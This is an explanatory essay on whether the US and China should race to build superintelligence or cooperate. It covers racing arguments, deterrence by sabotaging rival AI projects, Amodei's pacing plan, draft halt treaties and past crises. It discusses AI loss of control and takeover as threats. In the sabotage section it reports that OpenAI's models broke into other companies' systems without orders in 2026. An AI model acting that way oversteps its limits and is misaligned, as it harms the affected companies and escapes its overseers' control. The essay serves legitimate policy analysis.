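1. The first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage. AI that can do the work of scientists and engineers would speed up weapons research as well as economic growth. Aschenbrenner expects those who have it to "wield complete dominance over those who don't".
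2. A rival would misuse that advantage. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent.
3. The rival would not keep an agreement, so a treaty would favor whichever side cheated.
4. A leader can afford to be careful. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could "cash in" part of it to get safety right.

The fourth premise makes this an argument about safety as well as power. A country that is two years ahead can stop for a year to fix a dangerous model and still finish first, which it couldn't do in a close race.

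Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but report a further argument for it. Safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and capable models can also do some of the research themselves. Slowing AI would therefore slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set out the choice as a supporter of racing sees it (country A's payoff comes first):

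| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing gives A a higher payoff in both columns, but the table leaves out any damage that racing might do. Suppose that if either country races, both payoffs fall by 2 because war or a loss of control becomes more likely. A then gets only 2 from racing alone, less than the 3 it gets from joint restraint, and the choice becomes a trust dilemma. So the case for trying to win depends on how dangerous the race is.

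### If superintelligence is decisive

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would be decisive only under two conditions. The gain in military power would have to be sudden, because rivals could match a gradual one or intervene before it was complete. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Some analysts think it could do this by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why a better model should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics.

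Nobody can settle this before such a system exists, so Katzke and Futerman assume the premise is true and conclude that a race would then have three dangers.

The first is war. If an American project would leave China defenseless, China has a reason to attack it before it is finished, especially if it thinks it can keep the war limited. The United States escapes this danger only in one of three cases:

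- China doesn't realize what is at stake. But then the United States has no rival to race against.
- China doesn't know how far the project has advanced. But the United States would have to hide huge data centers, their power supply and the movements of many researchers.
- China thinks it can win. But then the race is so close that the leader has no time to spend on safety.

Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal the model, the United States has paid for a Chinese superintelligence as well as its own. If it can't, it will be more tempted to use force. Concentrating the work at a few secure sites would make theft harder but an attack easier.

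The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat the world's armies would be extremely dangerous if it escaped. The sudden leap in ability that gave it that power would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

The third danger is a coup at home, which would be much easier because the few people in charge of the AI would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China.

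Supporters of racing can reasonably argue that it might not provoke a war. Rendall and colleagues, though they oppose a race, doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Katzke and Futerman would reply that a government that dismisses it isn't racing. But that government might change its mind in three years, and any lead built up by then would be valuable. The lead would also be dangerous, because China would discover the threat when it was already far behind. Rendall and colleagues think a state in that position might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

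### When is racing the smaller risk?

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing makes sense. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. It should go ahead. The other rows of this table change one assumption at a time, with invented numbers:

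| Situation | Chance of the worst outcome if the US races | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's example | 10% | 20% |
| A verified agreement cuts the chance of a Chinese project to 5% | 10% | 5% |
| The US has only an 80% chance of winning | 28% | 20% |
| Racing also brings a 15% chance of a ruinous war | 24% | 20% |

The original example favors racing because it assumes that the United States is certain to finish first and that the race provokes nobody. Both assumptions are more plausible a month before the finish than several years before it. A country that starts early gives its rival time to respond, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they don't think China is.

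They also list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a chain of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. If each had an independent 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 14%. Rejecting two of the five would still leave a chance of about 9%.

### The rival's intentions

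Rendall and colleagues consider Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent totalitarian rule reasonable, but they object that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator in the United States. A supporter of racing can answer that American courts, elections and newspapers would have to fail first, while China has far fewer such checks. That is a good reason to prefer an American winner to a Chinese one. But who wins matters only if somebody stays in control of the AI, and a race makes that less likely.

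Chinese officials can also apply the second premise to the United States. In a 2024 essay, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who read that could conclude that an American lead would be intolerable and that China had to race.

The third premise, that rivals break agreements, has some historical support, since the Soviet Union secretly violated the ban on biological weapons. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That seems too optimistic in late 2026, when the leading candidates for superintelligence come from companies that also sell their models to the public, so an inspector would have to tell the next commercial model from a forbidden one.

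Winning wouldn't remove the need for inspectors. *Contain and verify*, by a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues that being first is not enough, because a good outcome for the United States might require stopping China from ever reaching a certain level of capability. Aschenbrenner also expected the winner to oversee an international safety regime. The United States would therefore still need to check Chinese data centers after the race. It would have more power to insist on inspections, but probably less goodwill from China. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could either intimidate China into accepting the safety regime or overthrow its government without unacceptable harm.

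### Can a leader spend its lead on safety?

A country that slows down to work on safety can gain only as much time as its lead. If the United States is 12 months ahead, it can stop for a year or work at half speed for two years. Either way, it gains 12 months for safety work, and China has caught up by the end.

If China could advance only 60% as fast as the United States at full speed, the United States could slow to 60% of its full speed and keep its lead indefinitely. Slowing a rival can therefore give a country far more time than a head start can, which is the best safety argument for chip controls.

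A leader also has to want to use its lead this way. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are better evidence of willingness, but the one in August held up training of its next models for only two weeks. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. The administration agreed with China on an incident channel, but this doesn't commit it to slowing down for safety.

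A leader can also give away its safety methods, which makes rivals safer without slowing the leader down. Rendall and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

### How big is the American lead?

The US lead over China in computing power is large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use electricity less efficiently.

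That is a fourteenfold gap, but better algorithms reduce the advantage it gives. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a sixth each year, then in about 18 months the Chinese site could train a model as capable as any Colossus 2 can train today. If it falls to a third each year, this would take nearly two and a half years. Both figures assume that China has equally good algorithms and doesn't enlarge the site. Comparing two sites is also weak evidence of how many chips each country could devote to one project.

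The lead in released models looks smaller. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, which matched recent American reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Goldstein and Salib (2025) concluded in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the rational American response was to collaborate. Amodei thought r1 was a less significant change, and told ChinaTalk that people new to the subject had misread its low cost, which continued an existing trend across the field. But Chinese developers have kept up since. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that Moonshot AI's model was quickly catching up with those of Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026.

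In Seth (2026), *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Anthropic blames distillation, or training on a better model's answers, for much of China's progress and asks for tighter export controls. If Anthropic is right, China would slow down somewhat if American companies did. *America First* asks whether the United States, as the only country able to produce a frontier model, could control the pace of AI development by itself. It might for a while, but a follower that stops copying and learns to innovate would be much harder to hold back. Comparisons of released models also leave out anything either country is keeping secret.

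### Threatening to sabotage the winner

Rivals could also try to stop each other from winning. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe such a system in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival trying to dominate the world through AI sabotages its project. It might start with covert cyberattacks on training and, if those fail, bomb the data centers. If every state expects this response, none has much reason to seek dominance through AI.

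Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind, and that several powers doing so would amount to "global Russian roulette". Wang is an unlikely opponent of a race, because the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025 he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that said "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

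Deterrence is attractive because it needs neither trust nor a treaty. It works only if the threat is credible, the rival's project can be detected in time, and an attack would not lead to a larger war.

A threat to bomb data centers in a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe unless the attacker thinks its survival is at stake. A cyberattack is more believable because the attacker can deny it, but it may not do enough damage. If each successful attack delayed a project by two months, the attacker would need six a year to stop its progress, and the target would improve its defenses after each one. Experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could delay a project enough. Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, make their case in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

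Knowing when to sabotage a project is even harder. A nuclear program eventually needs a test that other countries can detect, but an AI project can become much more dangerous inside an existing data center, with no new building and no change in electricity use. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its successors. This looks like an early stage of what the threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent, yet no government is known to have attacked an AI project over it. Unless there were secret attacks, rivals either did not see the acceleration or did not think it justified one.

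The attacker also can't decide alone how far a conflict goes. Katzke and Futerman think a state might launch a limited strike expecting the war to stay limited, but the target may see it as the start of a larger attack. A state could also mistake an accident for an attack. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems without orders from anyone. If an American model did the same to a Chinese data center, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect sabotage. The new incident channel could help if Washington used it quickly and Beijing believed the explanation.

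Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a place for carefully designed deterrence alongside cooperation. A threat would probably work better as the penalty for breaking an agreement than as a substitute for one. The agreement would define the forbidden project, and monitoring would give each side evidence if the other started it. Without such an agreement, each government has to guess which of its rival's activities would justify an attack and which of its own might provoke one.

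### Amodei's plan and Beijing's answer

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan that relies on both a lead and an agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
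3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

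The essay also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to act against smuggling and China's use of data centers abroad. Amodei expected such measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. His company had taken a similar position earlier, when Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argued for locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic expected that lead to make China more willing to discuss safety.

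The two halves of the plan support each other. If chip controls keep China behind, American companies can slow down before China agrees to anything. But a pause of a year or two would use up most or all of a 12- to 24-month lead, unless the controls kept slowing China during the pause.

Beijing objected to the combination. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". Stan observes that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. The foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called the argument contradictory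 because Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The controls would help Anthropic commercially, but that doesn't show that the safety argument is wrong.

Amodei also drew criticism from people who want to win the race. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy argued that under the plan, the United States would give up progress right away in exchange for Chinese cooperation that might never come.

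Whether chip controls help or hurt an agreement depends partly on what the United States would accept for lifting them. If Washington offered to sell chips to China in return for inspections, the controls would be leverage. Trager and colleagues' certification plan works this way, letting members refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that don't meet the standards. If Washington meant to keep the controls whatever China did, China would gain nothing by agreeing. Amodei's stated aim of widening the lead makes it easy for Chinese officials to assume that Washington does mean to keep them.

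American leverage also fades as Huawei's chips improve. China is harder to monitor if it makes its own chips, because American officials can't count those chips from Nvidia's sales records.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow China have already held back an international safety framework. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes an earlier essay by Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi supports export controls but thinks hostile language about China makes good outcomes less likely. The distinction is useful because a government can restrict chip sales without declaring that it wants to dominate the other country.

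So far, controls have not prevented talks. The day after the foreign ministry's statement, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The September and November summits also went ahead with the controls in place. But nothing agreed at the summits required inspections, so they don't show that China would accept more demanding steps while the controls remain.

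Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei said in December he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. China would have to let outsiders check its AI projects to meet that condition, and it would have more reason to agree if it could buy chips in return.

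## Can close cooperation make things worse?

A verifiable global freeze of the kind Amodei described in December would be a very close form of cooperation, and a draft of something similar already exists. Scher and colleagues presented it at IASEAI 2026, the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Besides its limits on training and its system for tracking chips, Scher and colleagues' full text sets out who would hold power and how they could use it:

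- The United States and China form an Executive Council. It acts only when both agree, and either can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day.
- Anyone who wants to train a model between the two thresholds, 10^22 and 10^24 operations, needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Nobody may give an existing model more than 10^23 operations of further training.
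- Governments restrict research on better training methods and on faster chips.
- Countries that stay outside the agreement may not own or run large groups of AI chips.
- If a country appears to be building superintelligence, any member may try to stop it. Members should normally start with measures such as sanctions, but may go on to sabotage or military strikes. The others promise not to retaliate.
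- A country can leave after 12 months' notice, but it has to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

Scher and colleagues admit that all this would deprive the world of some useful AI, end the United States' lead, and hurt industry and financial markets. They also admit that secrets might leak and that some of the new powers could help authoritarian governments. They still consider a race more dangerous. Weaker forms of cooperation require less sacrifice, but they can do harm in other ways.

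### Standards that suit the least willing

If an agreement needs everyone's consent, the least willing party decides how strict it is. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the most feasible agreement with China would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expected testing all models before release to be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI to be harder still. The easiest agreement would therefore do almost nothing about loss of control. This is one executive's forecast, but it fits the Paris Call, whose signers made firm promises mostly about things they could already do.

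A weak standard does not always make things worse. Suppose a careful country tests its models for 12 weeks, a careless one doesn't test at all, and they agree on a minimum of two weeks. If the careful country keeps testing for 12 weeks, the agreement helps because the careless country starts testing, and the least careful developers matter most for containment. The agreement does harm if the careful country cuts its tests to two weeks because two weeks now counts as safe, or if voters stop asking for more testing.

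There is little evidence that AI agreements have reassured people in this way. California, New York and Illinois still passed AI laws after companies made voluntary promises in Seoul in 2024.

Negotiators can also write an agreement that sets only minimum rules. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) lets every country adopt stricter rules and requires a review of its main limit at least once a year.

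Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, both members of the council have to agree to any lasting change, which makes the rules harder to weaken but also harder to tighten. The head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If one government blocked every update, better algorithms would steadily weaken the limit unless the restrictions on research held.

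### Does a slowdown protect the companies that propose it?

Safety rules can shield large companies from smaller competitors. A test that costs $50 million takes 0.5% of a company's yearly revenue if that revenue is $10 billion, but 50% if it is $100 million. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down raises a more direct problem, because competition would have given their customers better products sooner.

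Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini made this argument when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. The plaintiffs allege that the companies made an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei published his essay on pacing that day, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it within hours.

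Public support for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement to slow down. Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before starting to reassure the public about safety, but a company can do much of that work alone, for instance by letting in outside evaluators. The plaintiffs object to private companies deciding the matter among themselves, which their lead lawyer says would make AI more dangerous. They do not object to the companies asking for regulation, or even for an exemption.

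Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some members of Congress were already trying to pass an antitrust exemption. But *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want exemptions while they lobby for new regulation. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but the Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of the industry agreed with the administration on this point. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request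 a ruse and proposes another way to organize safety talks.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that courts could weigh safety against competition, and cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The court rejected the society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would need a similar defense. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so their answers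 may not represent the whole profession.

Strict antitrust law can also do harm by discouraging useful cooperation. ICLE, a law and economics research center, cites an analysis of a joint safety evaluation OpenAI and Anthropic carried out in 2025. The companies tested only models they had already released, and the analysis suggests that antitrust concerns may keep them from testing unreleased ones together. Fear of revealing trade secrets could also explain this limit. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) explores how antitrust policy could allow joint testing without giving up its core principles. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

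Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on who has to follow it. If only they slow down, smaller rivals can catch up, which is the opposite of what a cartel wants. If everyone needs a license to train a frontier model, the companies that already have one keep their advantage. A government could remove the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, though the companies would still lobby over how strict it should be.

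### The honest side waits

A country that keeps an agreement can lose its lead to one that cheats. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A secret program would be slower because it would have to hide its chips and staff, but a long agreement would give it time. If the honest country stopped when it was two years ahead, a hidden program working at a fifth of the normal speed would catch up in ten years. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would last for decades if necessary, which would be long enough for this to happen.

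The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft agreement relies mainly on detection, which is far from certain. The team argues that a coalition can deter and detect AI projects in countries that refuse to join if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That is convincing for a small country that has to buy its chips abroad, but less so for China or the United States, which would be running the coalition.

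Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member that suspects cheating can ask for a surprise inspection, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's order. But the order requires the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites, a flaw that better wording could fix. Each country would still have its own spies and satellites, and inspectors at the other's declared facilities. If those did not settle the matter, a worried government could quickly have to choose between doing nothing and using force.

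Suspicion could end the agreement even if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the halt and building superintelligence themselves.

### Who controls the controllers?

Stopping everyone from building something requires somebody to have power over everyone. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives most of that power to the United States and China, which make up its council. The council can amend the agreement without a vote of the other members, and it reviews any attack that a member carries out in the agreement's name. Because the council acts only by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself, but Brazil or India could not. Negotiators might add other powerful countries to the council, but the draft does not require it.

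The terms for leaving are harsh because a country that could leave an AI agreement with its data centers intact might follow the example of North Korea, which withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. But the terms also require a member with a legitimate complaint to surrender its most advanced computing before it can leave.

Each government would track chips and interview researchers in its own country, and might monitor where they worked. A government could misuse this system to silence critics. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, because perhaps one to ten people would control it if a private company built it first. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research.

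That reply depends on superintelligence being close. If it is, a few people may soon hold enormous power whether or not governments agree on anything. If it is 40 years away, governments would gain the new powers long before the danger they were meant to prevent. The proposal's supporters do not claim that a halt removes the problem. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate four possible futures on the risk of permanently locking in a bad regime or bad values:

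| Future | Loss of control | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| An international halt | Low | Low | Medium |
| A US government project to win the race | High | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | High | Medium |

The two people who made these judgments favor a halt, yet they do not expect one to reduce lock-in below today's level.

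Miotti's treaty would instead create an international agency and let it adjust the limits. That would give other countries more of a say, but it would also put one body in charge of a critical technology. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and supports preparing for restraint, counts concentrated power among the main ways restraint could backfire. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he doubts that an institution resembling a world government would be desirable even if it made AI much safer. A developer can slow down on its own without power over anyone else, but it can't stop its rivals from continuing.

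### Useful AI arrives late

A long halt would delay good uses of AI as well as dangerous ones. Miotti's treaty would also ban possessing or using models trained with more than 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were above that threshold by mid-2025. Their own draft lets people keep using existing models, and makes exceptions for safety testing, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that officials consider safe. But hospitals would still have to wait for any use that requires a more capable general model.

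The harm from delaying AI depends on what AI would have achieved. Suppose more advanced AI would save a million lives a year and an agreement delays it by ten years. The delay then loses 10 million lives, or about 0.13% of the world's 8 billion people, so it saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the chance of human extinction by more than 0.13 percentage points. If AI would save 10 million lives a year and the delay lasts 20 years, the cut has to exceed 2.5 points. Someone who thinks a race carries a 10% risk of extinction might still accept that delay if it removed at least a quarter of the risk.

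The extra time helps only if researchers can use it. Carlsmith warns that the most extreme bans focus on stopping AI and neglect the safety research that a pause is supposed to make time for. The draft is vulnerable to this objection because its ban on better training methods could also cover safety methods that make models more capable.

Either member of the council could also prolong the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once safety researchers have had years of success and agree on which methods work. But a government that profited from the halt could keep saying the evidence was not good enough.

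### A faster race if the agreement fails

Limits on AI development can make a later race faster than the one they stopped. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this argument against a different proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A. In that plan, the United States and China stop improving AI software around 2030, just before AI can rapidly improve itself, but keep building data centers. The added computing power would let them run large models whose reasoning people can read, which may be safer, but anyone who broke the deal could also use it to improve AI faster.

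The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make AI's self-improvement about five times as fast. Forethought uses this to calculate what would happen to a burst of progress that would have taken a year in 2030:

| The deal breaks down in | Computing power compared with 2030 | The same progress takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | Less than a day |

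The fivefold figure is a guess about something that has never happened, so the times in the table are rough, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. Shared software would add to the problem. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms and a joint body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could use all the banned algorithms at once.

To address this, Plan A proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's data centers. The Americans would build theirs in Mongolia, where China can reach them, and the Chinese would build theirs in Canada. American chips would also stop working unless China kept sending coded permission, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States.

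Forethought doubts that either side would carry out the threat, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centers would expect to lose its own. Fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear attacks, would therefore protect the cheat. The attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery, and by then these might make up most of the economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could start a war. Automating the attack would also contradict the promise about human involvement in military decisions that Bessent says Trump and Xi made.

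Forethought would rather stop building data centers and let software improve slowly. That would leave less unused computing power if the deal failed, and governments could still switch to building data centers later. The main drawbacks are that developers would lose the safety advantages of larger models, and that software is easier to steal than data center hardware. Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A despite its criticisms of the plan. A faster race could add much more risk if the chance of disaster is 10% than if it is already 99%.

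The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as training, so fewer unused algorithms should accumulate, but it lets factories keep making AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with plenty of chips could break out quickly, while one that had to rebuild its chip industry might need a decade or more. They still allow the chips because they expect monitoring to be good enough and because people want to keep using existing AI.

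### Safer methods, faster releases

Sharing safety research can also lead developers to take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman made a similar argument about cars in 1975. He argued that drivers responded to required seat belts and other safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which canceled out the benefit. Later research has mostly found that seat belts still save lives.

The same could happen with AI. If a company releases ten models a year and each has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident that year is about 18%. A method that halves the danger of each release brings this down to about 10%. If the company responds by releasing 15 models a year, the chance rises to about 14%, which is still below the original 18%. The risk exceeds its original level only if the company releases more than 20 models a year.

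Developers may also misjudge how much a new safety method helps. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms know exactly where the danger begins, so they can safely speed up as safety research improves. Real developers don't know this, and if they double their speed because of a method that makes only a 50% increase safe, they will be in more danger than before.

Close cooperation could make things worse mainly if developers share methods without agreeing on limits. An agreement to limit the pace of development would reduce this risk, provided the parties waited for evidence that a new method worked before raising the limit.

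### Which harms can better design reduce?

Better design helps most with weak standards, protected companies and overconfidence in new methods. Governments can let any country set stricter rules than the common ones, exempt small developers whose models are far from dangerous, and set limits on speed themselves instead of leaving that to the companies. None of these measures requires unusual trust. Better design can also reduce the risks of hidden programs and stored-up computing power, but only by making inspections more intrusive or leaving useful chips unbuilt.

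Any strong agreement causes delay and concentrates power. Limits strict enough to hold back dangerous models will probably hold back some useful ones too, and someone must have the power to enforce the rules if they are to stop a determined government. The design of an agreement affects how large these harms are, but the remedies interfere with each other.

Adding countries to the council would spread its power, but each new veto would make it harder to tighten a limit. If each member approves a given change 80% of the time, independently of the others, a council of two passes 64% of changes and a council of ten passes 11%. Majority voting would avoid this, but the United States and China would have to accept being outvoted on their own security. An expiry date would prevent a permanent halt, but companies and armies would prepare to race on the day it ended.

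Governments could also build the means to stop AI development without using them yet. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", and Barnett and Scher call it an off switch. Until governments used it, it would delay little useful AI, and it appeals to people who disagree about how likely a disaster is. But governments would still have to know where the chips were and be able to shut them down, which would give them much of the power from the start.

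## Have past crises made rivals cooperate?

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that governments that refuse inspections and binding limits in ordinary times might accept them after a disaster. AI policy specialists often call such an event a "warning shot" if it falls short of catastrophe but makes a larger danger clear to decision-makers.

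Rivals have sometimes cooperated after a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union reached two agreements within ten months of nearly going to war over Cuba, and both sides of the Cold War adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. But COVID-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl, and governments took more than five years to agree on a much-criticized treaty.

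### Why a crisis can open the way

The usual explanation comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how problems reached the US government's agenda. As Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, summarizes it, three things develop separately and have to meet before a policy can move:

- Policymakers recognize a problem that they think government can solve.
- Experts have a workable solution ready.
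- The politics are favorable, for instance because the public mood has shifted or a new government has taken office.

Kingdon used the term "policy window" for the moment when a recognized problem, an available solution and favorable politics come together. A crisis draws attention to the problem and may change the politics, but it usually leaves too little time to invent a solution.

Policy windows close quickly, and Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists Kingdon's reasons: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single proposal wins out. In the United States, for example, support for stricter gun laws can jump by up to 20% after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*.

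Kingdon explained the decisions of a single government, but a treaty needs several governments to have policy windows at the same time. Suppose a crisis makes each of two governments willing to act for six months, but one takes four months longer to see the danger. They then have only two months to agree. A disaster that hits both at the same time gives them longer.

Even then, a proposal that reaches the agenda may not be adopted. Signé describes later work that divides the window into two parts. In the first, a problem and a proposal come together. In the second, supporters have to get the proposal past everyone who can veto it. In the United States, that may include a third of the Senate if the agreement is a treaty.

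### Eight crises compared

Writers on AI governance often cite the following cases. The times run from the crisis to the main agreements.

| Crisis | Harm | Time to agreement | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | A near miss with nuclear war | 8 and 9 months | A hotline, then a ban on all nuclear tests except underground ones |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A partial meltdown with a negligible release of radiation | None | No treaty |
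| Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | About 40% less ozone over Antarctica in early spring than in the 1960s | Over 2 years | Binding cuts in the chemicals responsible |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across Europe and about 116,000 people evacuated at first | 5 months | Two conventions, on warning other countries and on emergency help |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | More than $2 trillion in lost asset value | 7 months to 2 years after Lehman Brothers failed | A new monitoring board and stricter rules for banks |
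| Fukushima, 2011 | A nuclear accident with the same top severity rating as Chernobyl | 6 months | A non-binding action plan |
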